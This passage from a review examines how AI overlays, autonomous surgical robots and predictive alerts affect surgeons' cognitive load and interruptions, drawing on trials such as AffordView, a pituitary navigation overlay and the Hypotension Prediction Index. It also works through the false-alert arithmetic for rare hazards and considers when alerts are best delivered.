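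The scale of the 1.52-point fall is unstated, but the scores are probably averages of ratings from 0 to 20, which would make the fall noticeable. Gu and colleagues report a standardised effect of −0.83, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so that standard deviation must be about 1.8 points. On a scale of 0 to 100, surgeons' ratings of two operations on different patients would then rarely differ by more than a few points, which is unlikely.

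### The pituitary simulation: more skill and more load

*Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery* tested an overlay that outlines anatomy at the base of the brain. Surgeons first tried it in simulated operations while thinking aloud, and the developers used their comments to refine the display of the model's confidence and the pedals that control the overlay. In a trial, 19 neurosurgeons (15 trainees and four experts) then removed simulated tumours with and without the AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart.

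The main endpoint was OSATS, a standard scale for rating surgeons' technical skill. The average score rose from 17.32 without AI to 19.79 with it (p = 0.027). Workload, measured by SURG-TLX, also rose, from 22.26 to 26.42 (p = 0.014). All 19 surgeons considered the system a useful training tool and gave it 75 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

Trainees' skill scores rose from 16.60 to 19.20. The paper describes experts' performance as high and stable, but the averages for trainees and for the whole group imply that the four experts also improved, from 20 to 22. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed only from 3.4 points to 2.8. The trial provides good evidence that trainees benefit, but four experts are too few to tell whether their two-point gain was real, so there is almost no evidence that experts don't benefit.

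The two studies' SURG-TLX scores may be on different scales, but standardised effects allow a rough comparison. If the pituitary researchers used a paired t-test, their p-value implies an effect of about +0.6.

| | AffordView | Pituitary simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Centres and enlarges the picture | Outlines anatomy and shows its confidence |
| Setting | 24 operations on patients | Simulated tumour removals |
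| Surgeons | 5 | 19 |
| Order of conditions | Alternated | Randomised |
| Change in SURG-TLX | −1.52 | +4.16 |
| Standardised effect | −0.83 | About +0.6 |
| Technical skill | Not scored | Improved by 2.47 points |

### Removing a task or adding something to check

The difference is most likely because AffordView removes a task, while the pituitary overlay adds one. With AffordView, the surgeon spends less time telling an assistant where to point the camera. The surgeon also has little to verify, because a badly centred picture is obvious at once and the ordinary view is still available.

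A wrong outline may not be obvious, so the surgeon has to check every outline against the tissue and the confidence score, as well as work the pedals.

Haak and colleagues provide a little more evidence that removing a task helps. They tested an instrument that changes its own tools inside the body, so the surgeon doesn't have to withdraw it and insert another. In operations on pigs, surgeons looked at the monitor 86.0% of the time with this instrument and 78.1% without it. Only two surgeons took part, and the difference was significant only when their results were pooled.

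An overlay can lower a surgeon's cognitive load if it saves more effort in searching than it takes to check. *Critical Anatomy-Preserving & Terrain-Augmenting Navigation (CAPTAiN)* (2025) tested a guidance system for laminectomy, in which surgeons remove bone from the back of the spine. Eleven people performed the operation on a simulator and rated its demands from 1 to 20. Average mental demand was 9.14 with guidance and 14.43 without it, and effort and frustration were also significantly lower with guidance. The system probably saved them the work of judging how close they were to structures they must not damage.

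Automating a camera does not necessarily lower cognitive load. *AutoCam* (2025) describes an extra camera that moves by itself during robotic surgery. Six people who tried it in a simulated task reported about the same mental demand as without it and more frustration, although none of the differences was significant in such a small group. Unlike AffordView, which improves the framing of a picture surgeons already know, an extra camera gives them another viewpoint to combine with the first.

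The explanation fits these results but is untested, because neither main study measured how much time or effort surgeons spent checking. Researchers could test it by showing the same surgeons outlines with and without a confidence score and using eye tracking to record how long they look at each outline.

### Other explanations for the two results

Surgeons in both studies knew when they were using AI, so their expectations could have affected their ratings. This is a bigger problem for AffordView, where surgeons who hoped the system would help may have rated their workload lower, although the brain and pupil measurements make it unlikely that this explains the whole effect. Surgeons in the pituitary trial reported a higher workload even though they liked the system. Their expectations probably worked against this result, which makes the rise more convincing.

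Novelty could explain some of the rise. In the first patient operations that used the pituitary system, Khan and colleagues noticed that the team paid more attention to the display in the first case and again when the researchers added an outline of the carotid arteries. Surgeons in the simulation may also have spent effort getting used to the overlay. If so, their load should fall with practice, but the trial did not follow them over months of use.

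A second monitor could also raise load by making surgeons look back and forth. Khan and colleagues showed their outlines on a secondary monitor, and if the simulation did the same, the screen's position may have caused some of the extra load. In that case, moving the outlines to the main picture would help, but they would cover tissue. Gu and colleagues gave surgeons two monitors in both conditions, so the presence of a second screen cannot explain their result. Measured load fell when the two monitors showed different pictures, even though surgeons then had more reason to switch between them.

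AffordView also enlarged the picture. Gu and colleagues write that the two conditions differed only in where the display was centred. But they had added automatic zooming before the live operations, after surgeons in an earlier survey saw no clear advantage in the system's zoom. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from magnification, which doesn't require predicting where the surgeon will work. Comparing AffordView with a picture enlarged around its own centre would show how much the prediction adds to magnification alone.

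Each pair of operations involved two different patients, and some gallbladders are much harder to remove than others. With only 12 pairs, the easier patients could have ended up in the AffordView group by chance. Because the conditions strictly alternated, staff could tell which came next, and they enrolled patients when researchers were available rather than consecutively. Someone could therefore have chosen an easy case for the new system, even unintentionally. Randomising the condition after enrolment would have prevented that. The main statistical test treated the 12 pairs as independent, although the same five surgeons performed all of them, so the p-values are probably too low.

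The comparison with beginners may also have exaggerated AffordView's benefit. Every camera assistant had taken part in fewer than five procedures, and an experienced assistant would probably have needed fewer instructions. A hospital with skilled assistants may therefore gain less than these results suggest.

These weaknesses leave the size of both effects uncertain, but their direction is more certain. Several kinds of measurement agree on the direction for AffordView. In the pituitary overlay study, the researchers randomised the order, and the surgeons had no obvious reason to exaggerate their workload. Neither result supports a general claim that AI lowers or raises a surgeon's cognitive load.

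### Why a low score does not show that load stayed the same

*Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* reports on a live overlay that can outline 18 kinds of organ, instrument and surgical material during stomach operations. Surgeons choose which ones to display. The chief surgeon filled in NASA-TLX after each of 15 operations, and the average score was 26.72 out of 100. The paper concludes that the AI "did not substantially increase cognitive burden".

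That conclusion needs a comparison, and the study had no operations without the overlay. The average workload score with it was 26.72, which would be an increase of about a third if the same surgeons would have averaged 20 without the overlay, but a decrease of about a quarter if they would have averaged 35. Treating the 15 ratings as independent gives a confidence interval of about 23 to 30 for the average with the overlay, but this does not help estimate the change.

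In the pituitary simulation, surgeons averaged 26.42 with AI, almost the same number, though the scales may differ. That score alone could easily have misled readers into calling the workload low and concluding that the overlay had no effect. Comparison with the same surgeons' scores without AI showed that their workload had increased.

Surgeons could also display the outlines for only a few minutes, and a brief rise in load would barely change a rating of the whole operation. None of the surgeons said the overlay distracted them, but this may only mean that they switched it off when it was not useful.

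Research on other surgical displays uses the same reasoning. *Early applications of apple vision pro in clinical medicine and medical education* describes two studies of surgeons who wore Apple's headset while operating. Average workload scores were 22.3 on NASA-TLX in one study and 22.24 on SURG-TLX in the other, and the review concludes from these scores that the headset imposes no excessive burden in routine operations. Most of the surgeons were highly experienced and may have found those operations easy with any display.

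A comparison group does not have to be large. If ratings varied as much as they did in the stomach operations, researchers could detect a five-point change with about 27 operations with the overlay and 27 without it. They would need more if a few surgeons performed most of the operations, because ratings from the same surgeon tend to be similar.

### Working beside a robot and supervising one

Autonomous robots can relieve surgeons of larger tasks than AffordView does. In *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, Barragan, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested a robot arm that clears blood by itself. Ten people used a da Vinci research robot to sew on a simulator that bled. In one condition, they had to press a pedal to switch between their instruments and the suction tool, which they did 11.2 times on average. In the other, the suction arm worked autonomously,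 and they could take control but rarely did.

Average NASA-TLX scores fell from 35.1 with manual suction to 23.0 with the autonomous arm, and completion time fell from 486 seconds to 334. However, an index of cognitive load calculated from brain signals and eye movements fell only from 0.585 to 0.527, which was not significant (p = 0.14). The index may have been too crude, because its model classified load correctly only about 80% of the time. People also moved their instruments faster when they did not have to manage suction. They may have worked nearly as hard from moment to moment but felt less burdened because the task was shorter and had fewer interruptions.

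The manual condition was also harder than most robotic surgery, where a human assistant usually handles suction. The experiment therefore shows that working with an autonomous arm is less demanding than doing both jobs alone, but not that it is less demanding than working with a human assistant.

*Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously. Where researchers measured workload, it often fell. About 70% of the studies concerned camera guidance, and all the evaluations used simulations, physical models or tissue outside the body. Because a robot's mistakes in these settings cannot harm a patient, people may watch it less closely than they would in an operation.

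One of the simulated experiments in the review shows why it matters which task the AI takes over. People and AI shared a cutting task, with one partner holding the tissue with grippers and the other controlling the heated cutting instrument. People found the cutting instrument about twice as demanding to control as the grippers, and the mixed teams had fewer collisions when the AI did the cutting. Giving the robot the cutting therefore seems likely to save a surgeon the most effort, but mistakes in cutting also do the most damage, so the surgeon might have to watch the robot so closely that much of the saving disappears.

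Direct evidence on that kind of supervision is scarce. *Reimagining partial thickness keratoplasty* (2024) describes a robot that sits on the eye and autonomously inserts a needle into the cornea. In tests on eyes outside the body, surgeons filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after inserting the needle by hand, with sensor guidance or by remote control. The researchers did not give them the questionnaire after autonomous insertions, perhaps because nobody was operating, so the study did not measure the surgeon's workload when supervising the robot.

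The closest comparison comes from outside surgery. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), 16 people placed objects with a robot arm while monitoring something else. They either steered the arm with a joystick or directed it partly with their gaze and supervised its movements. Average NASA-TLX workload scores were 32.54 with the joystick and 18.26 with supervisory control, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from about 4 to 24 points. Participants also finished faster with supervisory control, and the monitoring task slowed them less.

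This suggests that supervising a robot can free mental capacity for another task. But the supervisors had both tasks to do, so the result may not apply to a surgeon who only watches a robot and whose attention may drift.

### Whether a higher load should count against a system

A modest rise in cognitive load should not by itself count against a system that improves performance, because some of the extra effort may be what makes an overlay safe. A surgeon who accepts every outline has less to think about than one who checks each against the tissue, but is more likely to follow a wrong one. Surgeons in the gallbladder experiment with mock overlays accepted most of the wrong suggestions, which is a good reason to want more checking. A developer who aimed only to minimize workload might encourage surgeons to stop questioning the system.

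Researchers could test whether the extra effort is useful by measuring load separately for right and wrong outlines. If load rises mainly when an outline is doubtful, surgeons are probably concentrating where they need to. If it rises equally for every outline, the display may be hard to read, and a simpler one could reduce load without reducing safety.

The effort might also have improved performance without much help from the outlines. Surgeons in the pituitary trial may have slowed down and studied the anatomy more carefully because the AI drew their attention to it. If so, a simple reminder to stop and identify the arteries might achieve some of the same gain. A trial could include such a reminder as a third condition to measure what the AI adds beyond it.

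A higher cognitive load is worrying mainly because it leaves surgeons less capacity for emergencies. Despite the OSATS gain in routine simulation, a surgeon using the overlay may respond more slowly if an artery starts to bleed. Researchers could test this by adding an unexpected bleed to the simulation and comparing how quickly surgeons control it with and without the overlay. If the overlay delayed them, even a clear improvement in routine skill might not justify using it near a carotid artery.

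The balance also depends on who uses the system. A trainee supervised by a senior surgeon can accept a higher workload, especially if the effort helps them learn, but an expert who gains nothing from the outlines has no reason to. The pituitary trial's workload averages combine trainees and experts, so they cannot show whether the experts' workload rose. Since the surgeon controls the overlay with a pedal, an expert could keep it off until the anatomy becomes unclear.

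Cognitive load fell with AffordView, but Gu and colleagues did not score the surgeons' technical performance or test whether they noticed unexpected events. Cropping hides the edges of the picture, where a hot instrument might touch the bowel, although the full view remains on the other monitor. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which augmented-reality navigation helped surgeons aim more accurately but made them more likely to miss unexpected findings in plain sight. Keeping attention on a well-centred target might make an operation feel easier and also cause the surgeon to miss something beside it.

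## Measuring interruptions and designing AI alerts around them

An AI warning about a nearby duct or a bleeding vessel may interrupt the dissection, and the interruption may keep causing delays and mistakes after the surgeon resumes.

### How an interruption disrupts a task

Suppose a surgeon has put one clip on the cystic duct and is about to place a second when an alert sounds for bleeding elsewhere. While the surgeon deals with the bleeding, the intention to place the second clip fades from memory. On returning to the duct, the surgeon has to remember the next step or work it out from the picture, which takes time. A surgeon who wrongly believes that both clips are on may cut too early.

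Altmann and Trafton (2002) proposed a theory of this fading called memory for goals. A goal is an intention to do something, and its strength in memory falls with time unless the person rehearses it or sees a reminder. The strongest goal determines what the person does next. An interruption brings new goals while the old one weakens, so the person takes longer to recall the old goal and may do a different step instead.

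Researchers can measure three parts of this process. The interruption lag is the time from the first sign of an interruption until the person starts dealing with it, like the time a phone rings before someone answers. The resumption lag is the time from the end of the interruption until the first action on the suspended task. A resumption error is a mistake in picking the task up again, such as repeating or skipping a step. Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025) note in *Opportune moments for task interruptions* that interruptions increase these errors but often don't affect how well people perform a step once they have chosen the right one.

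Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, measured the resumption lag in 96 students who planned attacks with simulated tanks. Over an hour, the computer interrupted each student 30 times with a radar task that lasted 30 to 45 seconds. Students took 3.8 seconds on average to make their first move after an interruption, compared with 1.9 seconds between moves at other times:

$$\text{extra delay} = \text{resumption lag} - \text{usual time between actions} = 3.8 - 1.9 = 1.9 \text{ seconds}$$

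Two seconds could matter a great deal when an artery is bleeding, though they matter little during routine dissection. The students' total scores showed no clear pattern, partly because people can make up for an interruption by working faster afterwards. A disruption that shows up in the resumption lag may therefore not show up in the length of an operation.

The students had 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds' notice before each interruption, during which half of them could still see the tank display and the others saw a blank screen. With 8 seconds' notice, students who could see the display resumed faster. The advantage was borderline with 6 seconds and absent with 2 or 4. People therefore seem to use a few seconds' notice to memorize where they are in the task, as long as they can see it. This evidence is thin, because the effect across all four lengths of notice fell just short of significance (p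 = 0.060). But Hodgetts and Jones similarly found that a brief chance to prepare helped people resume a puzzle, and that changing the visual cues before they resumed made it harder.

Surgeons can easily lose such cues because blood collects, tissue slips and the camera drifts while they deal with something else. An alert that covers the picture also hides the cues, so a message beside the picture is probably safer. A surgeon interrupted while looking for a bleeding point may also forget which areas they had already checked. *A registered report on interruptions during visual search* (2026) points out that people returning to a search rely on memory for where they have looked.

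The alert's length and difficulty also matter. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis found that people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions. In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, people with greater working memory capacity resumed a changing task more accurately but no faster, so a study needs to record resumption errors as well as the lag.

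Researchers could time the resumption lag in an operation from video and instrument tracking. They would first need to decide what counts as resuming, because surgeons often move the camera or lift the tissue to get their bearings before they cut again. If that movement counts, the lag will look short even though dissection has not restarted. They would also need to compare the lag with the surgeon's usual pauses at the same stage, since a careful surgeon works more slowly near a duct.

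### Counting disruptions in the operating room

Most research in operating rooms counts flow disruptions, a broader category than interruptions. In *Associations of flow disruptions with patient, staff, and process outcomes*, Koch, Quartucci and colleagues (2023) include anything that might distract staff from their main task or interrupt it. A trained observer watched 61 robotic prostate removals and assigned each disruption to one of eight causes, such as equipment, teaching, miscommunication, or external events like phone calls and small talk. The observer also graded severity as 0 for a possible effect, 1 for a clear effect such as a break in the task, and 2 for a high risk to the patient. In the protocol *Using Flow Disruptions to Examine System Safety in Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, observers also record the time of each disruption so researchers can see which part of the operation it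 affected.

Observers seem to agree well on the cause and severity of disruptions, with Gwet's AC2 scores of 0.92 for cause and 0.89 for severity, where 1 is perfect agreement. The severity score is weaker evidence than it looks, because 91% of the disruptions in the main study received the lowest grade, 0. Two observers who each gave a 0 to a random 91% of events would agree about 84% of the time and still score above 0.8, since AC2 corrects little for chance agreement when one grade dominates. The score for cause is more convincing because the causes varied more.

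The observers recorded 4,027 disruptions, or 20.5 an hour. More than half were external events. Only 352, about 1.8 an hour, received a grade of 1 or 2, so fewer than one in ten was clearly an interruption in the strict sense. Some of those may have stopped a nurse or anaesthetist rather than the surgeon.

Other studies report very different rates. *A Concern for Intraoperative Distractions and Interference* counted 855 distractions in 76.75 hours of surgery, and *Impact of Surgical Table Orientation on Flow Disruptions and Movement Patterns* counted 1,001 disruptions in 38 children's operations.

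| Operations | Disruptions per hour | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic prostate removals | 20.5 | External events, including small talk |
| Mixed group of observed operations | 11.1 | People entering or leaving |
| Children's outpatient operations | About 106 | Problems with the room's layout |

The children's operations had five times the disruption rate of the prostate removals partly because the researchers were studying the position of the operating table. Layout accounted for 56.8% of the disruptions they counted, whereas Koch and colleagues' observers attributed only 14 of their 4,027 disruptions to the room. The surgeon was involved in only 14.9% of the disruptions in the children's operations, which would be roughly 16 an hour. Because researchers count such different things, these rates cannot show whether robotic surgery has more disruptions than open or keyhole surgery.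 The review *Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery* found that even studies confined to robotic surgery seldom shared clear definitions of their categories.

The total count is also a poor guide to how much disruptions burden the team. In the prostate study, Koch and colleagues found no association between the overall disruption rate and staff workload, which they measured with three SURG-TLX ratings from 0 to 100. But each additional equipment problem per hour was associated with a 4.4-point rise in the team's average workload. *A Concern for Intraoperative Distractions and Interference* likewise rated equipment problems as the most intrusive, though they were far less common than people walking in and out. An AI system that adds one fault an hour may therefore be worse for the surgeon than one that adds several trivial messages.

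Koch and colleagues found no significant link between disruptions and complications. This is weak evidence that disruptions are harmless, because complications occurred during only two of the 61 operations and afterwards in five patients.

### Whether interruptions lead to surgical errors

Robin Feuerbacher and colleagues had 18 trainee surgeons remove a simulated gallbladder with and without disturbances. Trainees made major errors in eight of the 18 disturbed procedures and one of the 18 quiet ones, MJA InSight+ (2012) reported. The disturbances were four distractions, including a ringing phone that someone else answered and a dropped metal tray, and two interruptions, in which someone asked the trainee how to treat a previous patient or why they had chosen surgery. According to Oregon State University, where Feuerbacher worked, the questions caused the most trouble, followed by other people's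 conversations.

The difference is large, but the disturbances came slightly more often than in real operations. Feuerbacher also cautioned that the result may not apply to experienced surgeons. Trainees did much worse in the afternoon when disturbed, and the researchers could not attribute this to ordinary fatigue.

Experience may not protect surgeons completely from interruptions. In *Impact of Acoustic and Interactive Disruptive Factors during Robot-Assisted Surgery*, surgeons with different levels of experience used a robotic simulator, and the more experienced coped no better with disturbances than the others. Surgeons worked more slowly and scored lower when someone interacted with them during a basic exercise, but noise during an advanced exercise made no significant difference. This doesn't establish that interaction does more harm than noise, because the difficulty of the exercises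 could also explain the result.

Interruptions do not always slow surgeons down. *Determining the Effect of External Stressors and Cognitive Distraction on Microsurgical Skills* found that stress and distraction made people faster but less accurate at simulated surgery on tiny vessels. Measured by speed alone, their performance would have appeared to improve.

A more realistic simulation found no immediate harm. In *Intraoperative dynamics of workflow disruptions and surgeons' technical performance failures* (Koch, Kullmann and colleagues, 2021), 11 surgeons injected cement into a model spine while working with a full surgical team. Tracking software recorded a failure whenever an instrument stayed for at least five seconds in a structure it should not have entered, such as the spinal cord. The researchers compared the minute before each of 53 failures with randomly chosen minutes that did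 not lead to one. Failures were about equally likely with and without a disruption (odds ratio 1.03).

The confidence interval for this odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.30, so the simulation could have missed a doubling of the odds. The disruptions were also mostly mild, lasting 13 seconds on average, and only ten of the 114 fell into categories where surgeons typically had to stop working. A resumption error that took more than a minute to cause damage would not have counted.

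The results of the gallbladder and spine simulations can therefore both be right. Surgeons may cope with background noise and brief remarks but make more mistakes when they have to think about something else and respond. An AI alert that requires a decision is more like Feuerbacher's questions than the dropped tray.

### What automation removes and what it adds

AI and robotics can remove some interruptions. AffordView reduced the number of spoken instructions to the camera assistant, and an instrument that changes its own tools spares the surgeon some waiting. Wong and Crowe (2023), in *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, list instrument changes among the main kinds of disruption, but consider the surgeon's separation from the patient and team the biggest contributor. A surgeon at a console has to ask for things that someone at the operating table could see were needed.

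New equipment also brings new interruptions, such as alerts, restarts, needless stops by a robot, and set-up faults like the one that affected the pituitary overlay. In the prostate study, coordination problems occurred 4.3 times an hour before surgeons reached the console and 1.3 times an hour once they were operating there. *Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery* also identifies docking the robot and placing its ports as stages prone to delay. A study that starts measuring when the overlay appears will miss most such problems.

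Resolving some faults takes much longer than giving an instruction. The same review describes a robotic surgery in which a curved needle caught on a port. The surgeon could not feel the resistance through the robot, and the needle broke off inside the patient. The team then had to search for it.

Comparing the number of interruptions with and without AI could therefore mislead. Suppose a system removes ten two-second camera instructions but needs one three-minute restart. The team has nine fewer interruptions but loses 160 more seconds. The difference for the surgeon is greater still, because surgeons can often say "left a bit" while dissecting, whereas a restart may force them to stop. Researchers can avoid this by reporting how long each interruption lasted, who had to stop and what they were doing at the time.

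### Why most alerts about rare hazards are false

Alerts cause many needless interruptions when the hazard they warn of is rare. Imagine that software checks for a hazard once a minute and that the hazard is present in 1% of those one-minute windows. The software's sensitivity is 90%, so it gives an alert in nine out of ten hazardous windows. Its specificity is 95%, so it stays silent in 19 out of 20 safe ones. The share of alerts that are true, known as the positive predictive value, is:

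$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{(0.01 \times 0.90) + (0.99 \times 0.05)} = \frac{0.0090}{0.0585} \approx 15\%$$

A two-hour operation has 120 windows, of which 1.2 are hazardous on average. The surgeon would receive about one true alert and six false ones.

| Assumptions | True alerts per operation | False alerts per operation | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.1 | 5.9 | 15% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 1.2 | 5.9 | 17% |
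| Specificity rises to 99% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 48% |
| Hazard in 5% of windows | 5.4 | 5.7 | 49% |
| Hazard in 0.1% of windows | 0.1 | 6.0 | 2% |

Raising specificity from 95% to 99% triples the share of alerts that are true, while catching every hazard barely changes it. Developers who want fewer pointless interruptions therefore gain more by improving specificity, or by limiting alerts to stages where the hazard is common.

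Even excellent software gives mostly false alerts for very rare events. Suppose it warned only of an imminent major bile duct injury, and one two-hour operation in 300 contained a single window in which that injury was imminent. At the original sensitivity and specificity, surgeons would receive about 2,000 false alerts for every true one. It makes more sense to warn about something more frequent that comes before the injury, such as an instrument working close to an unidentified duct.

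Specificity per frame does not show how many false alerts a surgeon would receive. A video model that classifies 24 frames a second processes about 173,000 frames in two hours, and at 95% specificity it would wrongly flag more than 8,500 of them. Many of those frames would show the same patch of smoke or blood, so the surgeon would receive fewer than 8,500 separate alerts. Cosma and colleagues recommend reporting false detections per unit of time, which is much closer to what the surgeon experiences.

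When false alerts are frequent, people develop alert fatigue and start to ignore alerts, including true ones. If surgeons act on only half of alerts, whether true or false, software with 90% sensitivity will prompt action on only 45% of hazards. Warner and colleagues describe hospital sepsis-detection software that looked accurate on paper but that clinicians often overrode and sometimes abandoned.

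Developers can filter out some false alerts by waiting for a second reading. In *AcumenTM hypotension prediction index guidance for prevention and treatment of hypotension*, Bao, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested software that showed a pop-up only when its score stayed above 85 for two updates, 20 seconds apart. If errors were independent, requiring two positive readings would cut a false-alert rate of 5% to 0.25% but reduce sensitivity from 90% to 81%. In practice, both effects would usually be smaller because successive readings tend to share the same error. A 20-second delay is acceptable when blood pressure is falling slowly but far too long when a blade is approaching a duct.

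A lockout, another filter, blocks further alerts for a set time after the first. *Prediction of hypotension events with physiologic vital sign signatures* used a 15-minute lockout, along with a second model that checked the first, to reduce alarm fatigue in intensive care. During dissection, a surgeon could encounter an unrelated hazard within those 15 minutes, so a surgical lockout would have to be shorter or apply only to repeated alerts about the same hazard.

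### When and how to deliver an alert

A continuous overlay doesn't make the surgeon stop, but it constantly adds something to look at. Cosma and colleagues think an intermittent prompt at a decision point may be easier to interpret than a permanently coloured picture. In gallbladder surgery, the obvious decision point is just before the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct. By then, the surgeon should have reached the "critical view of safety", which means clearing the surrounding tissue, separating the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver and confirming that only two structures enter the gallbladder. The surgeon should be pausing at this point anyway, so a prompt to check the view fits here.

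Prompting only at decision points also limits false alerts. If software made three checks in each operation and wrongly gave an alert in 5% of safe cases, the surgeon would receive a false alert about once every seven operations, rather than six times in each. But the software would not warn of hazards between those points, such as damage to a duct while the surgeon clears the tissue. Nobody has shown which design prevents more injuries, and Cosma and colleagues offer their preference only as a possibility.

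Pedal control lets the surgeon choose when to see an overlay. This should make the overlay less disruptive, because interruptions tend to do more harm when people cannot choose when to deal with them, as Altmann and Trafton note. Cosma and colleagues also want surgeons to be able to hide the overlay. But a surgeon who has mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct will see no reason to press the pedal. Pedals therefore suit overlays that surgeons consult when they are unsure much better than they suit warnings about unnoticed mistakes.

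Software could instead hold an alert until a pause. Warner and colleagues suggest giving anaesthetists short prompts at a natural break in the case rather than as soon as the model updates. Research outside surgery partly supports this. Hirsch and colleagues had 48 students classify digits in a fixed sequence of six steps, which people tend to remember as two groups of three. Interruptions before the third step were more disruptive than those before the fourth, where a new group began. They were also more disruptive than those before the second step, so being in the middle of a group did not fully explain the difference. In an earlier experiment that Hirsch and colleagues describe, interruptions at moments predicted to be suitable were less annoying, but the task was no easier to resume.

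Surgical steps are much longer than a digit task, so a pause between them may bring a greater benefit. Software would have to recognise the pause, for example when the surgeon withdraws an instrument or someone cleans the camera. It would also have to know how long the alert can wait:

$$\text{longest safe delay} = \text{time until harm} - \text{time the surgeon needs to respond}$$

If software predicts a hazard 60 seconds ahead and the surgeon needs 10 seconds to respond, it can hold the alert for up to 50 seconds. An alert sent five seconds before harm would be too late. Predictions of the time remaining will often be wrong, so developers would need to allow a generous margin.

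Grading alerts by urgency lets a system combine these designs. A simple scheme might look like this:

| Urgency | Example | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | An instrument is about to touch a duct | A sound and a mark at the spot, at once |
| Within a minute or so | Blood is slowly collecting at the edge of the picture | A short message at the next pause, or at a set deadline if no pause comes |
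| Low | The overlay will need recalibrating later | A small coloured flag that needs no response |

Only alerts in the top grade would need to interrupt the surgeon immediately. A middle-grade alert could start with a faint signal a few seconds before the message, so that the surgeon can finish a stitch and note where to resume. The scheme depends on the software grading hazards correctly, and developers may put too many in the top grade because a missed injury looks worse than a needless alert. Researchers should therefore report false alerts separately for each grade.

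### Blood-pressure alerts in practice

Anaesthetists already use predictive alerts in the operating room. The Hypotension Prediction Index, from Edwards Lifesciences, analyses the pulse wave in an artery and scores the likelihood of hypotension (low blood pressure) from 0 to 100. Hypotension is usually defined as an average arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Patients who have it during surgery have more kidney injuries, heart injuries and strokes afterwards, so an early warning could be valuable.

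*Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* reports that, in the index's original tests, sensitivity and specificity were both 92% five minutes before hypotension, and 88% and 87% fifteen minutes before. The developers compared pressures below 65 with those above 75 and left out the ones in between, which are the hardest to classify. They also excluded falls that clinicians had caused, for example by clamping a vessel. The index would therefore probably give a higher share of false alerts in ordinary use.

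*Hypotension Prediction Index for Prevention of Hypotension*, a randomised trial by Maheshwari and colleagues, found that the alerts made no difference to the amount of hypotension during surgery. Clinicians received guidance from the index for 105 of the 214 patients. The researchers averaged how far blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg over the whole operation, counting any time above 65 as zero. The median was 0.14 mmHg in both groups, equivalent to about five minutes at 60 mmHg in a three-hour operation.

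Clinicians gave no treatment after half of the alerts. Patients with guidance had less hypotension in episodes where clinicians intervened, but the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the results, and clinicians may have intervened in episodes that were easier to treat. *Feasibility of Hypotension Prediction Index-Guided Monitoring for Epidural Labor Analgesia* reports that Maheshwari and colleagues suggested simpler treatment instructions and a lower alert threshold to give more warning. The epidural trial therefore lowered its threshold to 75. A lower threshold gives clinicians more time but produces more alerts, and more of them are likely to be false.

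An anaesthetist may leave an alert untreated for good reason rather than because of alert fatigue. They may have just given a drug, or may know that the surgeon is about to release a clamp and that the pressure will recover. To distinguish good judgment from neglect, researchers would have to record why the anaesthetist didn't act and compare responses to true and false alerts, as they do for right and wrong overlays.

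*The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, a smaller trial with data from 99 patients, found a clear benefit. The same measure of hypotension was 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg without it. The guided patients in the two trials had almost the same amount of hypotension, but patients under ordinary care had less of it in Maheshwari and colleagues' trial, which left much less room for improvement. Acting on alerts also had a drawback in the smaller trial, where guided patients spent more time with high blood pressure.

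Bao and colleagues let staff ignore the alerts and reported a greater reduction in hypotension, from 25 minutes to 9. But they compared their 406 patients with patients from an earlier year. When they used a comparison group from the same period and adjusted for differences between the groups, the reduction shrank from 65% to 35%. Anaesthetists who knew they were in a study of hypotension may also have watched blood pressure more closely.

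Less hypotension has not clearly led to fewer complications. *Year in Review 2025* describes a lung-surgery trial of 150 patients by Habicher and colleagues, in which using the index reduced hypotension but not kidney injury, which occurred in 6.7% of patients with the index and 4.2% without. The largest of these trials, *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), randomised 917 patients at 28 hospitals. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of patients with the index and 7.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

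Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues did not record patients' blood pressure during surgery or how often staff followed the alerts. Staff may have ignored the alerts, which would call for better alerts, or they may have acted on them and prevented hypotension without protecting the kidneys, which would call for a different treatment target. The trial's data cannot show which happened. Researchers testing a surgical alert could avoid this problem by logging when each alert appeared, what the surgeon did next and how long that took.

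Surgeons would probably find such alerts harder to handle than anaesthetists do, because a surgeon may have only seconds to respond, with both hands on instruments inside the patient. An anaesthetist may have several minutes' warning and can give a drug without pausing a delicate manual task.

Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, compared the index with a simple pressure threshold on the time from alert to event, the share of alerts that were true and the share of events missed. The same measures would suit surgical alerts, which are also worth comparing with a simple rule, such as a reminder to check the anatomy before every clip.

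The share of alerts that are true is hard to measure once people act on them. A correct alert looks false if an anaesthetist responds and the pressure never falls, or if a surgeon moves an instrument away from a duct in time. Developers can avoid this problem by first running the system silently, as Cosma and colleagues recommend for surgical AI. The software records when it would have given an alert but shows nothing to the surgeon, and reviewers later check the video for the hazard. This gives the false-alert rate without interrupting anyone, but it cannot show how surgeons would respond.

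## How a surgical system detects that it may be wrong

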